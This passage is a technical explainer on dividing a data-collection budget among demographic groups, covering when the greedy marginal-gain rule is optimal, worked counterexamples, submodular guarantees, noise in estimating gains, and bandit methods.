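This formula is only a proxy for the marginal gain, and it leaves out price. It would keep favouring a group whose accuracy is low because of noise, even if more data hardly helped. But updating within a batch also works for the greedy rule. In the satellite example, a developer with 200 units to spend could work through 200 small purchases on paper, then order 100 images each from countries 1 and 4.

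Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, change the shares of all groups at once. They too follow a local slope, in this case that of the average accuracy across groups, but they calculate it from a formula instead of retraining the model for each possible purchase. The main inputs are the current shares and estimates of how easily the model can tell certain features apart, such as the species of a bird and the background of the photograph. The method doesn't account for different prices.

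In tests on three image datasets and one text dataset, following this slope improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal shares. Pan and colleagues picked the three starting points for these tests because the two directions differed there and their theory predicted a large advantage, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. Their theoretical model also suggests that a developer doesn't need to hit the best shares exactly. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures they calculated, many of them far from equal, reached at least 91.8%.

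## When does the greedy rule find the best allocation, and when does it fail?

The greedy rule never reverses an earlier choice, so it finds the best allocation only if the examples collected early belong in the best allocation for the whole budget. Whether they do depends on how the value of one group's data changes as the developer collects more from that group and from the others.

### Independent effects

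Cai and colleagues proved that the rule succeeds under these conditions:

- The learning curves are increasing and concave, so more data always helps, but each further example helps less.
- Utility is a weighted sum of the group performances.
- The effects of different groups' data are independent. An extra example from one group changes every performance by the same amount, however much the developer has collected from the other groups.

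If the developer starts with no data, knows every marginal gain exactly and spends the budget in steps of size s, the greedy rule reaches the highest utility of any allocation made up of whole steps.

In the proof, a batch is the set of examples bought in one step. Because the effects are independent, the utility each batch adds doesn't depend on what the developer buys from other groups, so the total gain from an allocation is the sum of the gains from its batches. Because the curves are concave, each batch from a group adds no more utility than the one before it. If the budget covers d steps, no allocation can gain more than the sum of the d largest batch gains.

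The greedy rule collects exactly those values. At each step, the developer compares the next batch from every group and buys the most valuable one. Later batches from a group are worth no more than its next one, so each purchase is the most valuable batch left.

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a separate model for each of two groups. Performance is √n_1 in group 1, where an example costs 1 unit, and 2√n_2 in group 2, where it costs 2. With equal weights and steps of 100 units, the batches have these values:

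| Batch | Group 1 (100 examples each) | Group 2 (50 examples each) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Second | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Third | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 2.7 | 3.8 |

With a budget of 500 units, the developer buys the five batches with the largest values in the table, worth 14.1, 10.0, 5.9, 4.5 and 4.1, in that order. This gives 200 examples from group 1 and 150 from group 2, with a utility of 38.6. A developer who could divide the money freely would buy 167 examples from each group and reach 38.7. *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (2026) proves that, for sums of concave curves like these, the greedy allocation approaches the best free division as the steps shrink.

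Separate models always meet the independence condition, because one group's data never enters another group's model. Cai and colleagues trained their polygenic risk scores this way. The logarithm of an increasing concave curve is also increasing and concave, so with separate models the proof also covers the sum of logarithms, as long as the developer starts with enough data for every group's performance to be above zero. The proof does not cover the penalty for inequality, which makes the groups' gains depend on each other.

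Operations researchers have known the underlying result for decades. Federgruen and Groenevelt (1986), in *The Greedy Procedure for Resource Allocation Problems*, credit it to Gross in 1956 and list later refinements and rediscoveries. Fox (1966), in *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis*, refined it by showing how to build up allocations in increments so that each is undominated, meaning that no other allocation does better for the same money or less. This is useful when a budget might be cut, because under the conditions of the theorem, a developer who has to stop after three steps already has the best allocation for the money spent.

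The greedy rule still finds the best allocation when a developer first reserves a minimum number of examples for every group. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a language model answering questions, where the same rule divides a fixed number of attempts among the questions after each has received a minimum number.

Maximum purchases are also harmless if they apply to single groups, or to sets of groups that are either separate or nested. Limits on sets that partly overlap can make the greedy rule fail. Suppose a developer wants recordings of women and men from the north and south of a country, but recruiters can supply at most one batch per sex and one per region. A batch is worth 10 for northern women, 9 for southern women, 9 for northern men and 1 for southern men. The greedy rule picks northern women first, which leaves only southern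 men, for a total of 11. Southern women and northern men would together be worth 18.

### Effects that overlap

When one model serves all groups, their effects are rarely independent. The effects overlap in the satellite example, but the greedy rule still found the best allocation there, so Cai and colleagues tested it on many similar problems with 2 to 10 groups. They drew the prices, the weights and the strength of each group's effect on every other group at random. Performance was either the square root or the logarithm of a weighted count of examples. The average difference between the greedy solution and the one found by standard optimisation software shrank to zero as the step size did.

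With these two curves, the best share for each group is the same whether a developer buys 500 units or 1,000, because doubling every purchase doesn't change how the allocations rank. It multiplies the sum of square roots by 1.41 and adds a constant to the sum of logarithms. A developer who stays close to those shares from the beginning therefore won't buy too much data for any group early on. The best shares can change with the budget if one group's curve levels off sooner than another's, so the tests are weak evidence about learning curves in general. Cai and colleagues also warn that the rule may not work well in every case.

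A constructed example shows how it can go wrong. Examples from three groups cost 1 unit each and the budget is 1,000. The developer wants to maximise M_1 + M_2, and collects from group 3 only because its data helps the other two:

M_1 = 1.6 × min(z_1, 500), where z_1 = n_1 + 0.6 n_3

M_2 = z_2, where z_2 = n_2 + 0.6 n_3

Performance in group 1 thus rises steadily until its effective sample z_1 reaches 500, and then stops. At the start, an example from group 1 adds 1.6 to utility and one from group 2 adds 1. One from group 3 adds 1.56 in total, 0.96 by improving performance in group 1 and 0.6 by improving it in group 2. The greedy rule therefore collects from group 1 until performance there stops improving, after 500 examples. An example from group 3 then adds only 0.6, compared with 1 for group 2, so the rule uses the other 500 units on group 2.

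| | Examples from groups 1, 2, 3 | M_1 | M_2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 500, 500, 0 | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Best | 0, 167, 833 | 800 | 667 | 1,467 |

The best allocation contains no examples from group 1. Each example from group 3 uses one unit of the budget but counts as 0.6 examples from each of the other two groups, or 1.2 in total. Collecting 833 of them brings the effective samples for groups 1 and 2 to 500 each and utility to 1,300, which is as much as the greedy rule achieves with the whole budget. The remaining 167 units go to group 2.

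With a budget of 500 units, the greedy rule would have been right, since 500 examples from group 1 give a utility of 800 and the same number from group 3 gives 780. It fails at 1,000 units because the best way to spend the first 500 is not part of the best way to spend the full budget. Smaller steps do not help. A developer who spent all 1,000 units in a single step would do better, because they would then compare the groups at the full budget, choose group 3 and reach a utility of 1,400.

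Swapping one example for another would not reveal the mistake. Replacing an example from group 1 with one from group 3 lowers utility by 0.04, and replacing one from group 2 lowers it by 0.4. Utility improves only if the developer gives up examples from both groups at once. Optimisation software would easily find the best allocation, but only if the developer knew the whole curves, because local estimates don't show where group 1 will stop improving.

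### The 63% guarantee

Even when effects overlap, there is a limit to how badly the greedy rule can do if data never lowers utility and returns diminish across all groups. Soma and Yoshida (2015), in *Maximizing Monotone Submodular Functions over the Integer Lattice*, give the exact condition for allocations written as lists of whole numbers. Let x and y be two allocations, measured in steps, where y includes at least as many steps from every group as x. Let f be the rise in utility above the starting allocation. For every group i,

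f(x + one step from i) − f(x) ≥ f(y + one step from i) − f(y)

If a batch is never worth more to a developer who already has more data, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible gain. According to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), this is among the best-known results in its field. The 1978 version covers the problem of choosing a limited number of distinct items. Gottschalk and Peis (2015) reach the same fraction in a more general setting in *Submodular Function Maximization over Distributive and Integer Lattices*.

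To see where the number comes from, suppose the budget covers r batches, the best allocation would gain V, and the greedy rule has gained G so far. Adding all r batches of the best allocation to the existing data would bring the total gain to at least V, because extra data does no harm. Together those batches would add at least V − G. Because returns diminish, each batch adds at least as much when added first as it does after the others, so at least one of them would add (V − G)/r or more by itself. The greedy rule picks the best available batch, so its next batch adds at least that much too.

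Each step therefore removes at least 1/r of the remaining shortfall, so after r steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/r)^r times V. This bound is 25% of V for two steps and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of steps grows.

The condition requires that a second batch from a group be worth no more than the first, and that a batch from one group not make another group's batch more valuable. Concave learning curves ensure only the first requirement. For example, √(n_1 n_2) is concave, but examples from one group are worthless until the developer has some from the other, so a developer starting with no data gains nothing from a single batch from either group. The constructed example with three groups meets both requirements, and the greedy rule achieves 89% of the best gain there.

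No method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible gain on every problem that meets the condition without an impractical amount of computing. Soma and Yoshida cite a proof of this that holds unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Particular problems, like the three-group example, can still be easy. The guarantee applies to the gain, not the final utility. If a developer starts at a utility of 60 and the best allocation would reach 80, the guaranteed utility is only 72.6.

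If returns diminish only approximately, the greedy rule has a weaker guarantee. Let γ be the smallest ratio, over all starting datasets and sets of added batches, of the sum of the batches' separate gains to their joint gain. The greedy rule achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain, which is 63% if γ is 1 and 39% if γ is 0.5.

All of this assumes every step costs the same. When data comes only in fixed lots at different prices, the rule can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the budget is 100 units, one clinic offers a small dataset that costs 1 unit and adds 2 to utility, and another offers a large one that costs 100 and adds 100. A developer following the rule buys the small dataset first, because it adds more utility per unit of money, and then can't afford the large one. Ranking the lots by total gain instead fails when a hundred small datasets would together add more utility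 than the large one. Soma and Yoshida get back to almost 63% by trying many small combinations of first purchases and completing each one greedily.

### Curves that start flat

Learning curves do not always show diminishing returns. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained more than 20 standard types of model on growing samples from 72 datasets and measured the error each time. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose at some point or the improvement sped up. Their test could produce up to 5% of such findings by chance.

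The share was below 4% for decision trees and for methods that combine many trees, but 28% for small neural networks, some of which improved suddenly after a flat stretch. Rescaling the inputs largely solved the problem for these networks. The curves describe whole datasets, not demographic groups, but a developer who uses tree-based models has less reason to worry.

Thresholds also occur in language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested how accurately the models completed facts from the biographies. Accuracy for a model with 410 million parameters was near zero when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training made little difference below the threshold. A smaller model trained on text that was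 20% biographies still had near-zero accuracy after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues suggest this happens because a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the total error most. A small source gets almost no capacity until its share of the data is large enough to compete. Memorising facts differs from recognising an accent, so the figures don't apply to demographic groups. But a small group could face a similar threshold in a model that learns mostly from other people's data.

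A threshold can make the greedy rule fail. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units, spends 100 at a time and pays 1 unit per example. Performance is √n_A in group A. In group B it is zero up to 300 examples and 2√(n_B − 300) after that. The first batch from group B would bring no gain, so the rule buys from group A. The same happens at every later step, so the rule spends the whole budget on group A and reaches a utility of 31.6. Buying 100 examples from A and 900 from B would have given 59.0.

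With a steep enough rise after the threshold, the greedy result can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best allocation, so there is no general guarantee here. Larger steps can help. With steps of 500, the first purchase from group B crosses the threshold and adds 28.3, compared with 22.4 for group A. The developer then buys only from B and reaches 52.9. However, if the first data from a group brings no improvement, the developer can't tell from that result whether more data would eventually help.

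### Data that does harm

The 63% guarantee also no longer holds if extra data can lower utility. The greedy rule counts harm to other groups, but only harm that is already visible. When a group has little data, the model already performs poorly on it, so its performance can't fall much yet.

Suppose a developer trains one model for two groups and can collect ten batches of data. Each batch from group 2 raises that group's performance by 2. Only one batch is available from group 1, and it raises group 1's performance by 2.1. But the two groups use the same words in different senses, so adding group 1's batch cuts group 2's performance to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Group 2's performance starts at zero, so adding that batch first doesn't lower it, and the greedy rule picks the batch from group 1. The nine batches from group 2 then add only 0.2 each, for a utility of 3.9, whereas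 ten batches from group 2 would have given 20.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) describes a similar case in which one item looks slightly better than the others at first, but choosing it removes every later gain. The greedy rule chooses that item, so the more purchases the developer could have made, the smaller the share of the best result the rule achieves.

The greedy rule's loss is limited if adding data can do only limited harm. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) considers problems with diminishing returns in which adding data can reduce utility, but never below a fraction m of its previous value. The greedy rule then achieves at least m times 63% of the best result, or 57% if m is 0.9. A variant that picks at random among the most promising additions can guarantee 37% of the best result on average, even if m is zero.

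A developer can also address this problem by leaving some of the data it owns out of training. In the example, excluding group 1's batch from the training set raises utility from 3.9 to 18. Training a separate model for each group raises it to 20.1, slightly more than ten batches from group 2 would give, and restores the independence that the theorem requires.

### Ties for last place

The greedy rule has a different problem when a developer cares only about the worst-off group. If two groups tie for last place, any purchase that helps only one of them has a measured gain of zero.

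Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, prove with a four-item example that the greedy rule can do arbitrarily badly when the goal is to maximize the minimum of several objectives. In a version for groups, groups 1 and 2 both have a performance of 10, and group 3's is much higher. A batch from group 1 or group 2 raises that group's performance by 5 and leaves the other's unchanged. A batch from group 3 raises the performance of groups 1 and 2 by 0.1 each. Only the batch from group 3 raises the minimum, so the greedy rule chooses it. Groups 1 and 2 stay tied, so the rule makes the same choice at every step. After ten steps the minimum is 11, whereas five batches each from groups 1 and 2 would have raised it to 35.

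As a remedy, Krause and colleagues propose replacing the minimum with a series of targets. The developer picks a target level and counts each group's performance only up to that level. The greedy rule then maximises the average of these capped performances until every group reaches the target. If there is enough money to reach the target, the developer tries a higher one, and if not, a lower one. With a target of 35, a batch from group 1 adds 5 to the sum of capped performances and a batch from group 3 adds only 0.2, so the rule correctly chooses group 1 over group 3.

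In a test on rainfall records from 167 places, this method chose far better measuring sites than the greedy rule did when the aim was to reduce the largest uncertainty at any place. It can always match the best possible minimum, but it may need a larger budget to do so.

If each group has its own model, a simpler solution is enough. Federgruen and Groenevelt show that judging an allocation only by its weakest group violates a condition for the greedy rule to be optimal. They also show that comparing allocations by their weakest groups first, then their second-weakest, and so on satisfies this condition, as long as every batch brings some improvement. The greedy rule then always collects the next batch from a group in last place, which makes it the same as worst-group sampling.

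To see why this works, let c be the highest level that the budget can bring every group to. While any group is below c, worst-group sampling buys data only for groups below c. It therefore spends no more on any group than that group needs to reach c, so the budget lasts until every group gets there. Unlike the theorem for weighted sums, this argument does not require diminishing returns, so with separate models, a curve that starts flat does not make the rule fail.

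## How can the gain from the next batch be estimated?

In the examples so far, the learning curves were known. In practice, a developer has to estimate every group's marginal gain at every step. This is hard because the gain is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the group's performance before and after the purchase, and both measurements contain errors. The developer also has to estimate the gain before buying the data, so the only evidence comes from earlier purchases.

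The gain from adding data for a group can be small. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. For some groups, accuracy hardly changed. In the most sensitive case, it rose by about 14 percentage points over the whole range, or about 1.4 points on average for each additional tenth of the dataset.

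### Noise from the test set

Suppose a model is right for 80% of a group, and the developer tests it on 500 people. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. If the developer tests the model before and after a purchase on two separate sets of 500, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. A gain of half a point is invisible at that scale.

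Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of test cases needed to detect a gain g:

n ≈ 7.85 × V / g²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single test case. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power) with a test that has a 5% false-positive rate. With separate test sets, V is about 0.32, so detecting a rise from 80% to 80.5% takes about 100,000 people in each set.

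Testing both models on the same people requires far fewer test cases. V is then roughly the share of people for whom exactly one of the two models is right. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, cases that both models get right or both get wrong do not show which model is better. If exactly one model is right for 5% of people, the developer needs about 16,000 test cases.

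The 5% may be optimistic. It implies that using the same people cuts the requirement by a factor of 6.4, but across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found factors between 1.3 and 5.4, with a median of 2.2. However, two models trained on nearly the same data should agree more often than two unrelated ones, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* reports disagreement of 2.5 to 7.5% for one kind of change to a system that answers questions about videos. A developer can check the 5% by counting the disagreements.

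The greedy rule only requires ranking the groups by gain, not proving that a gain exists, but even ranking is difficult with small test sets. Suppose the last batch improved accuracy by 0.5 points in one group and 0.2 points in another, and the models before and after the batch disagree on 5% of test cases in each group. With 500 test cases per group, each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, and the developer ranks the two groups correctly only 58% of the time. With 16,000 test cases per group, this rises to 88%.

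### Small groups

Few developers have 16,000 test cases from a small group. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined models that detect a narrowed heart valve from ultrasound scans. Only 27 of the 599 scans came from Black patients. For one model, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy in this group ran from 0 to 100%, so the test results were compatible with any level of accuracy.

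Comparisons between larger groups were unstable too. The dataset comes with three ready-made divisions into training and test scans, each with about 50 test scans from women and 70 from men. The same model's accuracy was 29 points higher for women in one division, 4 points lower in another and 7 points higher in the third. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a public hospital dataset in which a large gap between Black and white patients could easily have been due to chance, because the data contained few Black patients and few deaths.

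The usual formulas for uncertainty can fail for small groups. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups, uses a different formula for one common measure when a group has 50 or fewer cases, because the standard confidence interval misses the true value too often.

People used for testing can't also be used for training. If a developer can find only 1,000 people from a group, testing on 500 of them gives a standard error of 1.8 points but halves the training data. Testing on 100 leaves 900 for training but raises the standard error to 4 points. Cross-validation partly avoids this conflict. The developer trains ten models, each leaving out a different tenth of the people, and tests each model on the tenth it left out. Everyone is then tested once, but this takes ten times as much training.

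Unlabeled examples can help when people are easy to find and only the correct answers are expensive. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses several models' scores to estimate how likely each answer is for people whose true outcome is unknown. In a test on hospital records, this method reduced the error in measured group performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labeled examples alone. The method is less useful for a group whose members are hard to recruit.

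### Noise from training

Even with a perfect test set, the estimate would still be noisy, partly because it depends on which training examples are drawn. A lucky batch makes a group's data look more valuable than it usually is.

The other source is the training process. Many training programs shuffle the examples and make other random choices, all determined by a starting number called the seed. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore produce different models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured this effect by training a speech recogniser six times on the same 460 hours of recordings. For Black speakers, the group with the highest word error rate, the rate varied by 4.7 percentage points between seeds. The 95% confidence interval calculated from a single run's test set was only 1.8 points wide.

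More test data doesn't solve this problem. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the ratio between the worst and best group's error rates became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds stayed almost the same. A developer couldn't have spotted the unlucky runs with an ordinary quality check either. The six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on recordings similar to the training data, and the model that did best on those recordings did worst on a more varied collection.

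The effect was weaker after training on 960 hours of more varied speech. But it grew between 100 and 460 hours, so a developer can't assume that more data will reduce it. The tests covered one family of models, and other models may vary less. Still, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also found that, for a language model, variation between training runs was about twice the test's sampling error. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't remove the noise, because adding a batch still changes the order of the examples.

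*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents that play a grid-based game, separates such sources with a standard statistical model. In a simplified form, if a developer trains R pairs of models, with and without the latest batch, and tests them all on the same m people,

variance of the estimated gain = V_run / R + V_person / m + V_both / (R × m)

V_run is how much the true gain varies from one pair of runs to the next, and V_person is how much it varies from one person to the next. V_both is the variation that depends on the combination of run and person. Adding test cases does not reduce the V_run term. If the gain varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a half-point gain takes 32 pairs of runs, even with an unlimited test set.

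Models that generate text add another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. A developer can measure it by asking the model each question several times, and reduce it by averaging the results.

### A line through the last five measurements

Cai and colleagues' way of estimating the gain uses measurements the developer already has, at the cost of one trained model per purchase. For each group, Cai and colleagues proceed as follows:

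1. Take the last five measurements of the group's performance, with the number of training examples behind each one.
2. Fit a straight line. Its slope is the estimated gain per example, and the scatter of the points around the line gives the slope's standard error.
3. Draw a random number from a normal distribution that has the slope as its mean and the standard error as its standard deviation. Cut the distribution off at zero, so that the number is never negative.
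4. Multiply this number by the number of examples that the next step would buy and by the group weight.

The developer then buys from the group with the largest result. Suppose one group's measurements are:

| Training examples | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 71.8 |

The fitted line rises by 0.45 points per 100 examples, with a standard error of 0.15. A developer who compared only the last two measurements would have concluded that the latest batch lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

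Using more measurements reduces the effect of noise, but it includes older measurements from when each new example from the group improved performance more. For example, suppose that performance is the square root of the number of examples, that the developer has 900 examples, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The true gain from the next 100 examples would be about 1.62.

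| Measurements used | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Estimates from two measurements are nearly right on average, but noise makes any single one almost useless. Eight measurements give a stable estimate that is 37% too high. Five works best here, though fewer would be better if there were less noise or the curve bent more sharply.

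A curve could in principle avoid this bias. But when Alloula and colleagues tried fitting curves, the fits varied substantially with small changes in the data, so they used straight lines, even though they had nine training runs for every allocation.

The standard error in step 2 is only a rough guide. The formula assumes independent errors, but successive measurements share most of their training examples and usually the whole test set. Some of this sharing is harmless. For example, an unusually easy test set raises all five measurements about equally and leaves the slope unchanged. More seriously, five points are too few to estimate the scatter well. If they happen to lie close to a line, the standard error will be far too small.

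Fitting a line also requires at least two measurements, and estimating its standard error requires at least three. The developer therefore has to collect a few batches from every group, or train models on parts of the first dataset, before using the rule to choose a group.

### The random draw and the cut-off

If the developer used only the estimated slopes, a group with an unlucky series of measurements might never get another batch. The random draw prevents this. Suppose the group in the table has a slope of 0.45 per 100 examples with a standard error of 0.15, and another group has a slope of 0.10 per 100 examples with a standard error of 0.30. If their weights and prices are equal, the second group has the higher draw about 24% of the time, so it will probably get a new batch and a new measurement within a few steps.

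This is close to Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing between uncertain options, which picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Cai and colleagues describe the cut-off as a prior belief that more data cannot lower performance.

As a side effect, the cut-off favours groups with noisy measurements, because it removes the low half of a wide distribution but leaves the high half. If a group's slope is 0, the draws average 0.8 when its standard error is 1, but only 0.08 when its standard error is 0.1.

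This can change which group the developer usually buys from. If the competing group has a standard error of 0.80 instead of 0.30, it is chosen in 61% of the draws, although its estimated slope is less than a quarter of the other group's. Without the cut-off, it would be chosen in 33%. Small groups tend to have noisy measurements, so the cut-off will often favour them. A developer who wants to favour small groups should do so through the group weights, where the decision is visible. To limit the side effect, the developer could also rule out implausibly large slopes, for example any above the group's own earlier gains.

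The cut-off also keeps the estimated gain positive when a group's data actually lowers performance, so the rule may keep collecting data from that group.

Bootstrapping is a more thorough alternative. The developer draws many training sets at random from the examples already collected, allowing repeats, then trains a model on each and averages their performance. With 20 such sets, every measurement takes 20 rounds of training instead of one. Cai and colleagues considered this but found that it required too much computation for their genetic models. Averaging over more sets reduces the noise from seeds, but not the noise from the test set or from the original draw of people. Because of the repeats, each resampled set also contains only about 63% of the original examples, so a model trained on it performs like one trained on a smaller dataset.

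In the simulation, the version with a line and a random draw came close to the best allocation, falling slightly short because of noise. But the models were tested on about 100,000 simulated people from each group, far more than most developers have.

### Lucky winners and forgotten groups

The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose the next batch would add 0.5 points in each of ten groups, and every estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The largest estimate will average about 2.0 points, four times the true gain. The choice of group does no harm here, since all ten are equally good, but the estimate would badly mislead a developer who used it to decide whether another batch was worth its price. Estimating the chosen group's gain again on fresh test cases removes this error. For the same reason, the developer should measure the final model on a separate test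 set that was never used to choose purchases.

Picking the group with the highest estimated gain does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, one large group might have a true gain of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.2, while nine small groups each have a true gain of 0.3 and a standard error of 1.0. About nine times in ten, at least one small group's estimate will exceed the large group's by chance, and the developer will pick a small group.

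An overestimate is usually corrected, because the developer buys from that group and measures it again, but an underestimate can last until the budget runs out, because the developer buys elsewhere and the group's five measurements stay the same. The random draw helps only if the standard error is realistic. For example, accuracies of 70.0, 70.1, 70.0, 70.1 and 70.0 give a slope of 0 with a standard error of 0.02 points per 100 examples, so a group with these figures will almost never win a draw.

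The simplest remedy is to set a minimum for each group, such as one batch in every ten steps. Another is to rank the groups by an upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. With a multiple of 2, the slopes of 0.45 ± 0.15 and 0.10 ± 0.30 have bounds of 0.75 and 0.70. The developer keeps buying from the first group but switches to the second once the first group's slope has fallen slightly.

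Upper bounds also favour groups with noisy measurements, because the developer is expected to learn the most from buying data for them. This reasoning fails if the noise comes mainly from a small test set, because more training data won't make the measurements much more precise, whereas putting part of each purchase into the test set would.

### Bandits with falling rewards

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player has several machines, or arms, and a fixed number of pulls. Each pull gives a reward, and the player tries to maximize the total reward while learning which arms give high rewards. In data collection, an arm is a group, a pull is the purchase of one batch, and the reward is that batch's marginal gain. When returns diminish and the groups' effects are independent, an arm's reward falls with each pull of that arm and otherwise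 stays the same.

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) proved in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* that always taking the largest next reward is optimal if the player knows these falling rewards in advance. This is essentially the same as the theorem for independent groups. They also studied a player who doesn't know the rewards in advance but observes each one exactly after a pull. This player can pull every arm once, then always choose the arm whose last reward was the largest.

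In the earlier example of two separate models, this method loses little. Successive batches were worth 10.0, 4.1 and 3.2 in group 1, and 14.1, 5.9 and 4.5 in group 2. After one batch from each, the last rewards are 10.0 and 14.1, so the developer buys from group 2 and gains 5.9. Group 1's last reward is now larger, so the developer buys there and gains 4.1. The total after four batches is 34.1, compared with a best possible total of 34.5. With a fifth batch, bought from group 2, the total matches the best possible for five.

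In general, the player wastes at most one pull on each arm, so if no reward exceeds 1, the total loss is at most the number of arms, however long the game lasts. But if each observation may be wrong by up to ε, the possible loss grows by ε with every pull. Over 40 pulls, errors of half a point could add 20 points to the loss, which may be more than the total gain from all the data. Heidari and colleagues left random noise as an open question.

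*Rotting Bandits* (2017) studied the case of random noise, and Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) improved on its results in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*. Old rewards are out of date and a few recent ones are too noisy, which is the same difficulty as in choosing how many measurements to fit a line through. Their method tries windows of increasing length. It first compares the latest reward from each arm and sets aside any arm that trails the best by more than chance could explain. It repeats this with the average of the last two rewards, then the last three, until the window covers the whole history of one of the remaining arms, and then pulls that arm.

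The algorithm drops an arm only on strong evidence and next pulls the least-used of the rest, so bad luck is unlikely to starve an arm of pulls. Seznec and colleagues proved that with K arms and T pulls, the expected loss grows roughly as √(K × T). The average loss per pull therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, about as fast as when rewards don't fall.

Data collection rarely goes on long enough for this to help much. With two groups, 40 steps, and noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the largest possible gain, the proven limit on the loss is about 31 times the largest gain, while the total gain can't exceed 40 times that amount. The method is also very cautious. After 20 batches from each group, it sets a group aside only if its average gain trails by about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. A developer whose gains are smaller than the noise would end up sampling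 the groups almost equally.

Averaging the gains from past batches gives a more precise estimate than bandit theory would suggest. Each marginal gain is the difference between two successive measurements of performance, whereas bandit theory usually assumes that each reward has its own independent noise. If the developer overestimates performance after the third batch, the third gain looks too large and the fourth too small by the same amount. These errors cancel in the average, leaving only the errors in the first and last measurements. With four gains, the standard error is half what it would be if the noise in each gain were independent.

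The improving bandit is a related model that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum and Ravichandran (2024) study arms whose rewards rise with every pull by smaller and smaller amounts, like a learning curve. The reward is the arm's current level of performance, not the latest gain, and the player collects it only when pulling that arm. The best plan is to pull a single arm throughout. This setup suits a developer who is training several competing models and will keep only the best.

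The improving problem is also much harder. Two arms can rise identically for half of the game before one levels off, and by then it is too late to switch. Blum and Ravichandran prove that, with k arms, no method can guarantee more than 3/√k of the best total, which is 30% for 100 arms. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) shows that better guarantees are possible when the curves rise steeply at first. If they initially rise at least as fast as a square root does, the guaranteed fraction of the best total shrinks roughly as 1/∛k instead of 1/√k.

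These pessimistic results do not apply to a developer collecting data for several groups, because every group's final performance counts towards utility. Apart from any cross-group effects, a group also keeps the performance it has reached while the developer buys data for other groups. A method designed for improving bandits would search for the single best group and spend the rest of the budget on it.

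## Can a small pilot sample show where data will help most?

A developer who follows the greedy rule has to retrain and test the model after every purchase. Another option is to plan the whole collection at once, using a pilot sample, which is a small dataset from every group. The developer trains models on parts of the sample and fits a complete learning curve for each group. These curves forecast the results of any allocation, so the developer can choose the allocation with the best forecast and order all the data in one batch.

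### One formula for every group

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for these curves. It takes the one that Chen and colleagues used and adds a term for the total amount of data. If n_k of the N training examples come from group k,

error of group k ≈ σ_k² / n_k^p + τ_k² / N^q + δ_k

- The first term is error that only the group's own examples can remove. The number σ_k sets its size, and the exponent p sets how quickly it falls.
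- The second term is error that any example can remove, whichever group it comes from. Here τ_k sets the size and q the speed.
- The floor δ_k is the error that remains with unlimited data.

τ_k is zero when each group has a separate model, and σ_k is zero when group membership is irrelevant to the prediction. Most shared models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from d facts about each person, using the same coefficients for everyone plus a constant that differs between groups. Everyone's data helps estimate the coefficients, but only a group's own data helps estimate its constant. If the noise has variance v, the group's squared error is v, plus v/n_k for the constant, plus roughly v × d/N for the coefficients, so p and q are both 1.

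The formula treats all other groups alike and assumes their data never does harm. It also applies only above some minimum number of examples per group.

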